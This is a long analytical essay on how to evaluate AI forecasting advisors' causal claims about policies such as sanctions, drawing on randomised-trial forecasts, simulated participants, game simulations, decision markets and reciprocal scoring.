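To decide between the two advisors by scoring forecasts for targets that the sender left alone, a tester would need to know how the sender chose its cases. If 30% of those targets concede, the result appears to support the sceptic, but the optimist's 10% was about the targets that the sender sanctioned. If senders leave the easier disputes alone, the optimist can consistently forecast 30% for the unsanctioned targets and maintain that the sanctioned ones would have conceded only 10% of the time without sanctions.

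### Does forecasting skill carry over?

It is still reasonable to expect good forecasters to give better causal advice. Bastani and colleagues list causal reasoning among the skills that accurate forecasting demands, and an advisor with no idea what influences governments would presumably struggle with a new kind of dispute. However, a system can also forecast well from past frequencies and market prices. In the invented world of 200 disputes, the advisor with the better score was wrong about the direction of sanctions' effect. Evaluators therefore need to measure how far forecasting skill carries over to causal advice.

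The little evidence available is discouraging. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Alexander's account is second-hand, and the models have improved since. But the experts he spoke to in November 2026 still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected it to improve gradually. The institute is preparing a new test.

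Conditional questions are also easier than causal ones. In Alexander's example, the economy may be more likely to do badly after a Democratic victory because a bad economy helped the Democrats win. One proposed remedy is to have the AI forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare a Democratic victory with a Republican one while holding the prior state of the economy, any war and other factors fixed. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but feasible for software. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. Like the adjustment for difficulty in the 200 disputes, this method can't correct for factors that nobody thought to include or that the AI judges wrongly.

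Forecasting skill can also fail to carry over from one subject to another. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He cites a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems that year. One miss on a 5% forecast proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a real weakness. Nobody has shown whether the forecasters have a similar weakness on sanctions.

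### Is it enough to beat the human advisors?

A defender of AI advisors could reply that this standard is unfair, because the AI only needs to be better than the people it replaces. A ministry has to get its advice from somewhere. No one has validated its human experts' causal claims either, and Tetlock found that such experts forecast poorly.

The argument is right that a lack of validation is no reason to prefer humans, since nobody can check an official's counterfactuals either. The AI is also cheaper and faster. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten got an AI forecast citing 212 sources for $8 in five minutes, where a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. If the two were equally good, a ministry could afford to ask the AI about many more options.

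But the argument assumes that someone can tell which advisor is better. Forecasts can be checked against what happened, and the AI will often win. Showing that the AI's causal claims are better than the official's requires knowing the counterfactual, just as showing that they are right does. If the official is the sceptic from the earlier example and the AI is the optimist, a forecasting contest won't show which of them to replace.

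An AI can also be more accurate than an official and still be too inaccurate to act on. Suppose sanctions would lower the chance of a concession by 5 percentage points. An official who estimates that they would raise it by 20 points is off by 25, and an AI that estimates a 12-point rise is off by 17. The AI's estimate is closer, but a minister who follows either one will impose sanctions that make a concession less likely. Comparing advisors can help a ministry choose whom to consult, but it can't justify trusting the answer more than the evidence supports.

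Replacing many advisors with one AI can make their collective judgment less reliable, even if the AI is as accurate as each advisor. If five officials each have a 30% chance of being wrong about whether sanctions would help, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time. Five offices that consult the same AI may all make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little and the majority will still be wrong close to 30% of the time. Officials share errors too, especially if they trained together and read the same cables, so the real difference will be smaller. Comparing one official with one AI would not show this difference.

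Harford adds that forecasting is often valuable beyond the number it produces, because it makes experts and decision makers think through a problem together. A ministry could keep that benefit by having officials write down their own estimates before they see the AI's.

### What a fair comparison would need

The Metaculus contests are a good model for the forecasting part. In spring 2026, Metaculus drew the 99 shared questions at random from a larger set and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten bots for the AI team by their results on 198 other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not earn a bot a place. But the professionals had three days per question and could talk to each other, while each bot had an hour and a half.

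For a ministry, giving the experts and the AI the same information is harder. The ministry's experts read diplomatic cables that a commercial AI has never seen, and the AI can read thousands of pages that no official has time for. A tester can give both the same file to compare their judgement, or let each use everything it normally has to see which serves the ministry better in practice. Both tests are useful, but a tester who confuses them could mistake better access to information for better reasoning. Where a market price exists, the tester should either hide it from everyone or report how much the experts and the AI each improve on it.

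The result also depends on whether the AI is compared with individual experts or a group. In spring 2026 the AI team was nearly level with the team of professionals, yet nine of the ten professionals individually beat every individual bot. By summer only four of the ten did. Groups do well because their members' errors partly cancel. If two officials give chances of 20% and 60% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, but their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. An average forecast never scores worse than the average of its members' Brier scores. Adding weak members can still make a group's forecasts worse, and in the summer contest a team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the best ten. A ministry should compare the AI with whomever it usually relies on, whether that is one desk officer or a committee.

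Finally, the test has to include causal questions. Before the sender decides, the AI and the experts should each state the chance of a concession with sanctions and the chance without them, and say exactly what "without" means. The tester can later score only the forecast for the option the sender chose. Recording both forecasts would still show where the AI and the experts agree about what will happen but disagree about what sanctions would change. To find out who is right about effects, the tester needs questions from outside diplomacy where researchers have measured the effect, such as questions about the results of randomised experiments.

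## Can an advisor be tested where the causal effect is known?

A randomised experiment measures, with a known margin of error, the kind of causal effect that we cannot observe in the record of sanctions. A tester can ask an AI system to predict that effect before the results are public and later score the answer against them. Simulations allow a similar test, because a tester can run the same history once with a policy and once without it. In both settings, an optimist and a sceptic about the policy would get different scores. However, neither setting involves real governments in a real dispute.

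### Trials with no published results

Economists planning an experiment often register it publicly, describing the intervention, the participants and the outcomes before the results are known. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave such plans to six AI models without web access and asked them to forecast the effects. Vivalt tested each model only on papers that first appeared after its training cutoff. There were 1,459 questions from 36 papers overall, and 862 questions from 21 papers for the newest model, GPT-6 Astra. One question was how much a set of pricing schemes would change the chance that a visitor to a shop bought something.

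Vivalt expressed all effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies, to compare effects on different outcomes. A yes-or-no outcome that occurs 20% of the time has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. For such an outcome, Astra's median error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2 percentage points.

When most effects are small, a forecaster can have a small median error without knowing anything. Suppose nine of ten programmes have an effect of 0.02 standard deviations and the other has an effect of 0.50. Someone who always forecasts zero has a median error of 0.02, better than Astra's, but misses the only programme worth funding. Mean squared error penalises such misses heavily, but it too means little until it is compared with the error of simple rules.

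| Forecast | Mean squared error, papers count equally | Mean squared error, questions count equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.0162 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.0254 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.0255 |

When each paper counted equally, Astra's squared error was 39% lower than from guessing the average of the other papers and 47% lower than from always guessing zero. When each question counted equally, it was 36% lower than from either rule. Some of the remaining error is chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could avoid. For the 19 papers where Vivalt could subtract this variation, Astra's error fell to 0.015, compared with 0.032 for guessing the average and 0.038 for guessing zero.

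The models also gave a range for each effect that was supposed to contain the reported result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, and those from the oldest, GPT-5.1, contained it 65.3% of the time. Errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard the effect was to predict. A minister would find that useful in an advisor if it also held for sanctions.

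Leakage probably doesn't explain these results. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of each paper's findings and asked the models to report any results they remembered. The models reported none for the papers in the study, but did recognise some results from papers Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosures. The models still beat the average of the other papers after Vivalt removed up to half of them, starting with the ones the models had forecast best.

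Selection is a bigger concern. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions and dropped about nine-tenths of them, mostly because they had no matching result in the published papers. She also chose studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer, but a foreign ministry asking about a dispute has no such plan to provide.

Even if sanctions were as predictable as these trials, an advisor's estimate would be rough. Astra's root mean squared error is about 0.15 standard deviations, or 6 percentage points for an outcome that occurs 20% of the time. An estimate that sanctions would raise the probability of such an outcome by 15 points would therefore have a typical error of about 6 points.

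### Right order, wrong size

A project before Vivalt's compared a model with human forecasters instead of simple rules. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans under each condition, then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict each effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public at GPT-4's training cutoff.

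In another 15 very large studies, with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those for experts' pooled forecasts. According to the economist Steve Bickley, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

However, GPT-4 systematically exaggerated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. Correlation does not measure this error. Suppose three policies would raise an outcome by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model forecasts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is perfect, but the forecasts are off by 2, 4 and 6 points, as far off as if the model had forecast zero every time.

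A ministry could use such a ranking to choose among several kinds of sanctions, but it could not use the forecasts to decide whether to impose sanctions at all, which depends on the size of the effect. If sanctions would add 5 points to the chance of a concession worth $100 million and would cost $7 million, the expected result is a loss of $2 million. An advisor that overestimates the effect as 10 points would instead predict an expected gain of $3 million.

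The newer models seem to exaggerate less. In Vivalt's data, the line relating real effects to Astra's forecasts has a slope of 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean no overall exaggeration, and forecasts that were always twice the real effect would give a slope of 0.5.

### Simulated participants

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also tried Ashokkumar and colleagues' method on foreign policy in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They reran three published experiments with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. The first tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. The second tested whether more deaths in a military incident make people more likely to see it as deliberate, and the third tested whether people like a proposal less when it comes from an adversary. Participants decided alone, in groups of equals,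 or as advisers to a leader who made the final choice.

For people deciding alone, the simulation reached the right conclusion in all three experiments, finding an effect in the first two and no clear effect in the third. GPT-4o needed a profile of each participant to do this. Without the profiles, it wrongly found an effect in the third experiment. For groups, the simulated effect had the same sign as the human one in five of six comparisons, and four of the six also matched on statistical significance. Coin tosses would get at least five of six signs right about 11% of the time. The human results came out in 2022, before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so recall could also have helped.

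The simulation did not help identify who responds most. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 ways in which an effect might vary with a participant's characteristics. The human and simulated results agreed on 91 of them, but in all 91 both showed no significant variation. The human data showed six significant patterns, and the simulation reproduced none of them. Zhu and colleagues also tried adding simulated participants to correct a human sample that overrepresented certain groups, but this increased the average error.

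Simulated participants did worse still in two field trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden, where researchers offered one group 200 kronor to get vaccinated. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and four smaller models as released. It also tested the smaller models after training them on related studies, on a pilot sample of 20% of the trial's participants or villages, or on both. It compared the predictions with results from people the models had not seen.

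| Source of the estimate | Effect of the Swedish payment on vaccination (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Real participants | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o as released | 4.2 |
| Four models trained on related studies | −5, 8, 20 and 45 |
| Four models trained on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| The pilot's own raw difference | 1.6 |

The trial's results were public before GPT-4o was trained, so its impressive estimate may have come from having seen them. It also put the effect of cash in Ghana at about −5 points, when the real effect was more than +10. The models trained on the pilot predicted overall vaccination rates well, mostly because they had copied those rates from the pilot. Their estimates of the effects were no more accurate than the pilot's own estimates or a forecast of no effect. In Ghana, they had largely learned which pilot villages got vaccinated, which was little help in predicting vaccination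 in other villages.

In Sweden, the models trained only on the pilot were also reasonably good at predicting which individuals would get vaccinated, but they missed most of the payment's effect. Batistoni and colleagues explain that an effect of 5 percentage points changes the Brier score by only about 0.002, so a model can ignore it and still predict individuals well. A sanctions advisor with a good forecasting record can likewise miss the effect of sanctions. Batistoni and colleagues conclude that testers should check how well simulated participants forecast the intended effect rather than how closely they resemble people.

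These failures don't contradict Vivalt's results. Batistoni and colleagues used older and mostly small models, and asked them how each participant would behave instead of asking for the effect. They also studied only eight effects, measured with a lot of noise. But a ministry wants to know one effect in one place, and a model with good average accuracy over hundreds of trials can still be far off on that one.

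### Forty well-known policies

Experiments mostly test small interventions on individuals. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) gets closer to government policy by using 40 published evaluations on topics such as minimum wages, welfare reform and gun laws. Each had at least one peer-reviewed study with a credible method for estimating the effect. Four models answered questions about the direction of each effect, ten times with each of five prompt wordings. Of the 8,000 answers, 79.6% were correct.

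| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.6% |

The overall figure overstates how well the models predict policy effects. For 14 of the policies, the question was whether a stated effect had occurred, and the models were right 98.7% of the time. But the correct answer was "no" for at least 13 of those 14, so a system that always answered "no" would have scored at least 93%. For the other 26 policies, the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. They were right 69.3% of the time on these, compared with 33% for random guessing.

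The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Accuracy was 80.8% with a plain question and 95.5% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. It fell to 57.1% when the prompt cited a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. On the 26 harder questions, it fell from 72% to 34.2%, about the same as guessing. An official who mentions that colleagues expect sanctions to achieve nothing could therefore get that opinion back as if it were an independent assessment. A test with only neutral questions would miss this weakness.

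He chose policies whose evaluations were prominent enough to be in the models' training data, so the models may have remembered the correct answers. He argues that they weren't simply recalling results, because they did no better on studies with more citations. Only 39% of answers were correct for one of the most cited studies, which found that fining parents for collecting children late from day care increased lateness. This suggests that having a study in the training data doesn't ensure a correct answer. But all 40 studies were well known, so the lack of a link with citations is weak evidence that recall played no part. The benchmark also tests only the direction of an effect, and some of its answers are still in dispute, such as whether laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increase violent crime.

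### Histories that can run twice

A trial gives an average effect, but a minister asks about the effect in one case. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock gives an example of how hard such questions are. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American conservatives said Reagan had won the Cold War, and liberals said the Soviet economy had been failing anyway. Both claims sounded factual, but they depended on what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election.

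Tetlock was then taking part in a programme on such questions run by IARPA, the agency behind the earlier forecasting tournament. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that analysts draw lessons from the past by judging what would have happened otherwise, but that little research had examined how accurate those judgements are. The programme's question was how history would have changed if someone had acted differently on a given date. Because nobody can rerun real history, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations.

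FOCUS offers a useful design for a test. IARPA credits the programme with helping analysts answer such questions correctly, but its public summary gives no accuracy figures, and the programme's page refers readers to Google Scholar for publications.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) apply the idea to AI using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. They save a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster only a written report on the state of each civilisation. They then copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy and let the computer play on. They score forecasts about the changed world against what happens in it, at intervals up to turn 270. Because the researchers make the change, the result is not confounded by what the civilisation would have chosen itself.

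Lee and colleagues tested two changes to a civilisation, switching its government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They measured whether telling a model about the change moved its forecast closer to what happened in the changed world. On average, the forecasts of all nine models they compared moved closer, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

These gains show that the models adjusted in a useful direction, but not that they estimated the effect correctly. Suppose a change raises the chance of some event from 20% to 60%, and a model forecasts 20% without the change and 25% with it. In the changed world, moving the forecast from 20% to 25% improves the expected Brier score from 0.40 to about 0.36. That gain of nearly 0.04 is typical of those that Lee and colleagues report, even though the model estimates an effect of 5 percentage points and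 the true effect is 40 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo test on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, by asking the question with an added "if" clause that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, close to the 0.169 without the clause. With the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. They take this as a sign that the model responds to the content of the change and not just to the word "if".

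That is reasonable, but a worse score is not evidence that it responded well. The result is also hard to reconcile with the positive gains of the other nine models. The 0.169 may be the score in the unchanged game. The model in the example above would score 0.16 in that game and 0.36 in the changed one, while still showing a small gain. Alternatively, Opus 4.5 may have misjudged what a republic does.

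If each version is run only once, the difference between them also depends on luck. Lee and colleagues suggest running each starting position many times and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. This would settle the disagreement between the optimist, who thinks sanctions add 20 percentage points to the chance of a concession, and the sceptic, who thinks they add nothing. If a simulated target conceded in 300 of 1,000 runs with sanctions and 300 of 1,000 without, the estimated effect would be zero, give or take about 4 points, and the optimist would clearly be wrong.

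Simulations could also show whether an advisor confuses conditional and interventional forecasts. A civilisation that becomes a republic on its own may already be richer or more stable than others. A tester could ask the advisor how such civilisations usually fare, and then how a civilisation would fare if the tester made it a republic. An advisor that gives the same answer to both questions when the true answers differ has made the mistake that matters most for sanctions. Lee and colleagues plan to include questions of the first kind but have not yet released any.

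Lee and colleagues call the interventions demonstrations because there are too few for a full benchmark. The nine models read the reports almost perfectly but were not very good at the game's ordinary yes-or-no questions, with average Brier scores from 0.220 to 0.313. There is not yet a good human standard for the game, because in a pilot with ten people, the group's average forecast was no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

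### From trials and games to sanctions

Goyal and colleagues describe effects measured in a simulation as conditional on the simulator. A simulation can inform policy only if its outcome rates with and without the policy are close to the real ones. In online communities, researchers can compare a simulation with the measured effects of real bans and rule changes. For sanctions, the real rate without the policy is the counterfactual, which is never observed, so nobody can check the simulator against it.

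Trials measure real effects, but an advisor's success at predicting them may partly reflect skill at generalising from earlier trials. A model asked about a cash payment has probably read about many experiments with cash payments, each with a fairly trustworthy result. On sanctions, it has read only the confounded record and arguments about it. An advisor could therefore do well on trials and still do badly on sanctions, where it had no good evidence to learn from.

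The people in these trials also had little reason to resist. A Swede offered 200 kronor to get vaccinated doesn't refuse in order to discourage future offers, but a government may refuse a demand to discourage future ones. Freeciv has opponents, but they follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill against them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. Forecasting agents have already shown this kind of weakness when faced with real bargaining, where they sometimes treated a threat as a commitment.

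Randomized trials also can't test how an advisor handles a government's reasons for acting, because chance decides where the policy is applied. A good advisor should treat a government's interest in sanctions as a sign of a hard dispute and lower its estimate of the chance of a concession, both with and without sanctions. It should not count that reduction as an effect of the sanctions.

Convincing evidence of transfer would come from tests that add these features one at a time. Testers could start with interventions that no earlier trial has studied, and check whether the advisor still beats a forecast of zero effect and whether its forecast ranges widen enough to stay reliable. They could then use experiments whose subjects gain by resisting, such as firms picked at random for tax audits. A diplomatic game with human players would come closer still to a real dispute, if many groups started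 from the same scenario and a lottery decided which senders imposed sanctions. The stakes would be lower than in a real dispute, but the targets could bluff and hold out.

Experimenters could let some senders in the game choose whether to impose sanctions and decide by lottery for the rest, to show the effect of selection. The advisor would forecast the results for both groups. If it understood why senders choose sanctions, it would predict the gap between the two.

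Testers would also need to separate causal skill from general ability. Across 30 models, scores on ForecastBench-Sim's ordinary questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on part of the real-world ForecastBench. But across a slightly larger set of models, the ForecastBench-Sim scores had a correlation of 0.48 with a general index of AI capability, so the first correlation may exist only because better models are better at most things. Testers would learn more by comparing advisors of similar general ability and checking whether those that forecast trials best also do best in the diplomatic game. With ten advisors, the correlation between the two sets of scores would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

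Sanctions offer one intermediate test. An advisor could forecast how much trade new sanctions will destroy, and researchers could later estimate the actual loss. Even the best estimates of lost trade have wide margins of error, and a tester would need many cases to tell a good advisor from a mediocre one. But the test would involve real governments and firms that adapt to sanctions, which the trials and Freeciv lack. It would not show whether the advisor knows when lost trade makes a government concede.

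## Can a claim that will never resolve still be scored?

Experiments and simulations can show how well an advisor predicts effects in other settings, but a ministry also wants to score the advisor's claims about the ministry's own disputes. If the advisor says that sanctions would raise the chance of a concession from 20% to 35%, one of those numbers will never have an outcome to compare it with. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing outcome: a lottery, the judgement of other forecasters, the advisor's own answers to related questions, and cases where the effect must be zero.

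### Two honest answers, one wrong conclusion

The simplest approach is to ask the advisor whether the target will concede if the sender imposes sanctions, and whether it will concede if the sender does not. Once the sender has decided, the tester scores the forecast that matches the decision and discards the other. The difference between the two forecasts is not necessarily the effect of sanctions.

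In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) use the example of mask mandates to explain the mistake. Governments are more likely to order masks when many people are dying, so an honest forecaster may expect more deaths given a mandate while believing that mandates save lives. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to be mild or severe, and a mandate would cut deaths by a fifth in either case.

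| | Mild epidemic | Severe epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| Chance that the government orders masks | 10% | 90% |

When a mask mandate is imposed, the epidemic is severe with probability 90%, so the forecaster expects 0.9 × 320,000 + 0.1 × 80,000 = 296,000 deaths. Without a mandate, the forecast is 0.1 × 400,000 + 0.9 × 100,000 = 130,000. Both forecasts are correct and would score well, but a minister who subtracts one from the other will conclude that the mandate causes 166,000 deaths, when it would save 50,000 lives on average. The same error can arise in the invented world of 200 disputes, where the correct forecasts are 30% with sanctions and 50% without, although sanctions add 10 points.

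Karger and colleagues therefore ask forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately, with everything else at that moment unchanged. They measure the effect as the difference between this forecast and an ordinary forecast of what will happen. The ordinary forecast already includes some chance that the policy starts anyway, which shrinks the measured effect. If the sender has a 40% chance of imposing sanctions, for reasons unrelated to the target's resolve, the ordinary forecast in the 20%-to-35% example is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 35 = 26%, and the measured effect is 9 points instead of 15. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a question that assumes the policy does not start immediately.

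With that wording, these are the right questions, but ordinary events cannot settle them, because a sender that imposes sanctions for its own reasons does not impose them with all else unchanged.

### Markets that refund the losing option

Conditional prediction markets have the same problem. A contract might pay $1 if the target of sanctions concedes and refund every trader if the sender never imposes them. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, imagines a market on nuclear war, conditional on the American president ordering a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would mix the danger of the zone itself with what the order revealed about the president's appetite for other risks. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a society that follows such prices and makes the wrong decision.

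Promising in advance to obey the market does not help. In another of Dynomight's examples, coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that this result is heads. Whoever runs the market will flip the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay out. If they discover that it always lands tails, the price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

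Robin Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes the result of a real market on these coins, in which traders bid B far above A before learning which kind of coin it was. Hanson, the economist who proposed decision markets in 1999, thinks the problem is avoidable. It arises when the decision maker acts on information that appeared after traders set the price. He suggests that decision makers announce each decision just before making it and let people with inside information trade. His *Decision Selection Bias* reports that serious distortions are rare across the range of cases it examines.

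These remedies may work for a company deciding whether to replace its chief executive. They are harder to use for sanctions, because a foreign ministry acts on secret intelligence. If its officials traded on that intelligence, the target could learn some of it from the market price.

### Leaving a little to chance

Refunds can also reward lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever has the higher market forecast of being profitable. The market gives solar a chance of 2/3 and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because the market's wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert instead claims that wind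 has no chance, the company will choose solar, and the expert can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that a market can give experts the right incentives only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen. The organiser then divides the chosen option's score by the chance p that it would be chosen. Because each option is scored with probability p, its expected score is p × (1/p) × score, the same as if the organiser could observe every option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for all the questions if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones count for more.

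A lottery also removes the confounding, because the draw determines which disputes get sanctions. The ministry can still use secret intelligence to set the odds for each dispute, as long as it records those odds and follows the result of the draw.

Suppose a ministry is fairly sure that sanctions are a bad idea and gives them a 5% chance of being chosen, so forecasts about sanctions get a weight of 20 (1/0.05) when sanctions are imposed. An advisor has forecast a 35% chance that the target concedes under sanctions. If sanctions are imposed, the weight raises the forecast's Brier score from 0.42 to 8.45 if the target concedes, and from 0.12 to 2.45 if it does not. If they are not imposed, as happens in 19 disputes out of 20 on average, the forecast scores 0. If 35% is the true chance, the average score is still about 0.23, but the standard deviation rises from 0.14 to 1.18.

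That noise makes it hard to tell a good advisor from a bad one. Suppose a rival advisor estimates a 20% chance of concession under sanctions when the true chance is 35%. The table shows how many disputes a tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, calculated with the same formula as for backtests.

| Chance of sanctions in each dispute | Weight | Disputes needed |
|---|---|---|
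| 100% | 1 | about 320 |
| 50% | 2 | about 640 |
| 20% | 5 | about 1,600 |
| 5% | 20 | about 6,500 |

The larger sanctions dataset has 1,412 cases from six decades, so a 5% lottery would take centuries. A coin toss would be much quicker, but few governments would accept one. Even at 5%, the ministry must sometimes choose the option it believes is worse, and Chen and colleagues note that experts may doubt it will do so. The method is better suited to small decisions that a government makes thousands of times, such as which shipments to inspect at customs.

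*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the same idea into tradable contracts. When the lottery has a 5% chance of selecting sanctions, a contract would pay $20 if sanctions are selected and the target concedes. A trader who puts the chance of concession at 35% would value it at 0.05 × 0.35 × $20 = $0.35, so the price can still be read as a 35% forecast. But if the lottery does not select sanctions, the trader loses the stake instead of getting a refund.

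There are ways to avoid the lottery, but they have drawbacks. Chen and colleagues show that a company can pay a single expert a share of its profit and ask only for a recommendation. This gives the expert good reason to recommend the best option, but it doesn't test how much difference that option made. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on observable proxies for the consequences of each option. For sanctions, a tester would need a proxy that is observable whatever the sender does and that tracks what sanctions would have achieved, and it is hard to think of one.

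### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which needs neither a lottery nor an outcome. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that cannot communicate, and asks both teams the same questions. Each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to try to answer accurately should therefore do the same.

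The formal argument relies on equilibria, situations in which nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. All three are equilibria, since anyone who switched to a different answer would lose the prize.

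Karger and colleagues rule out low-effort answers by assuming that Anna always works hard and that Bob and Charlie know that at least one person does. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. Under these assumptions, 500 million is the only equilibrium.

Under these assumptions, forecasters may work hard and agree, but their shared answer may still be wrong. In a more general version of the argument, each forecaster's estimate is noisy, but the errors average out to zero. Suppose instead that sanctions add 5 percentage points to the chance of a concession, but everyone has read the same optimistic studies and their estimates centre on 15. Each forecaster still does best by reporting their own estimate, so both teams will settle near 15 and receive their prizes.

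The method can also penalize forecasters for using what they know. A forecaster who has found an obscure article will ignore it if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams do not help with a secret cable, which the other team has no chance of finding. Forecasters might also coordinate across teams, which anonymity makes harder.

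In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people about ten quantities that would be known within weeks, such as the oil price and Covid cases in India. They randomly assigned each person to one of three payment schemes. Errors are in standard deviations from the average of the group with no accuracy incentive, and lower is better.

| What the prize depended on | Median error |
|---|---|
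| Accuracy against the real outcome | −0.53 |
| Closeness to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Luck alone | −0.34 |

People paid to match the panel were therefore about as accurate as people paid to match actual outcomes. They did slightly worse on a secondary measure covering their whole range of estimates (−0.51 against −0.61). But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize for predicting actual outcomes. The study shows that people forecast well when they try to match experts who are rewarded for accuracy. It does not test two panels rewarded only for matching each other, which a ministry would have to use for causal claims.

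The second study did use two such panels. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, and how many would die if the country immediately adopted each of 11 policies or two bundles. The teams' rankings of the policies by estimated lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. Both teams thought a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives.

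Despite this agreement, their forecasts were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Errors like these also affect estimates of what a policy would do. The forecasters thought a mask mandate would save about 30,000 lives in 2020, or 11% of the deaths they expected. If the 11% was right, a mandate would have prevented about 41,000 of the actual deaths.

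Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters ranked as the best single policy, although the orders researchers studied were often looser. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of insight because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out, forecasters could match the best study by all reading it.

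After the tournament, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes deviated from their exact beliefs when reporting, typically by a small amount. A ministry should want to know when two panels disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong, but panels that agree may both be right or may both have made the same mistake.

### Will a panel of AI models agree for the wrong reason?

A ministry could run reciprocal scoring cheaply with AI models, but models trained on much of the same text may share the errors in that text. If a developer also trained the models to match each other, they could come to agree without learning anything about sanctions.

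*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. This high correlation proves little, because Spiro subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. If half of all events happen, and two forecasters independently choose random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

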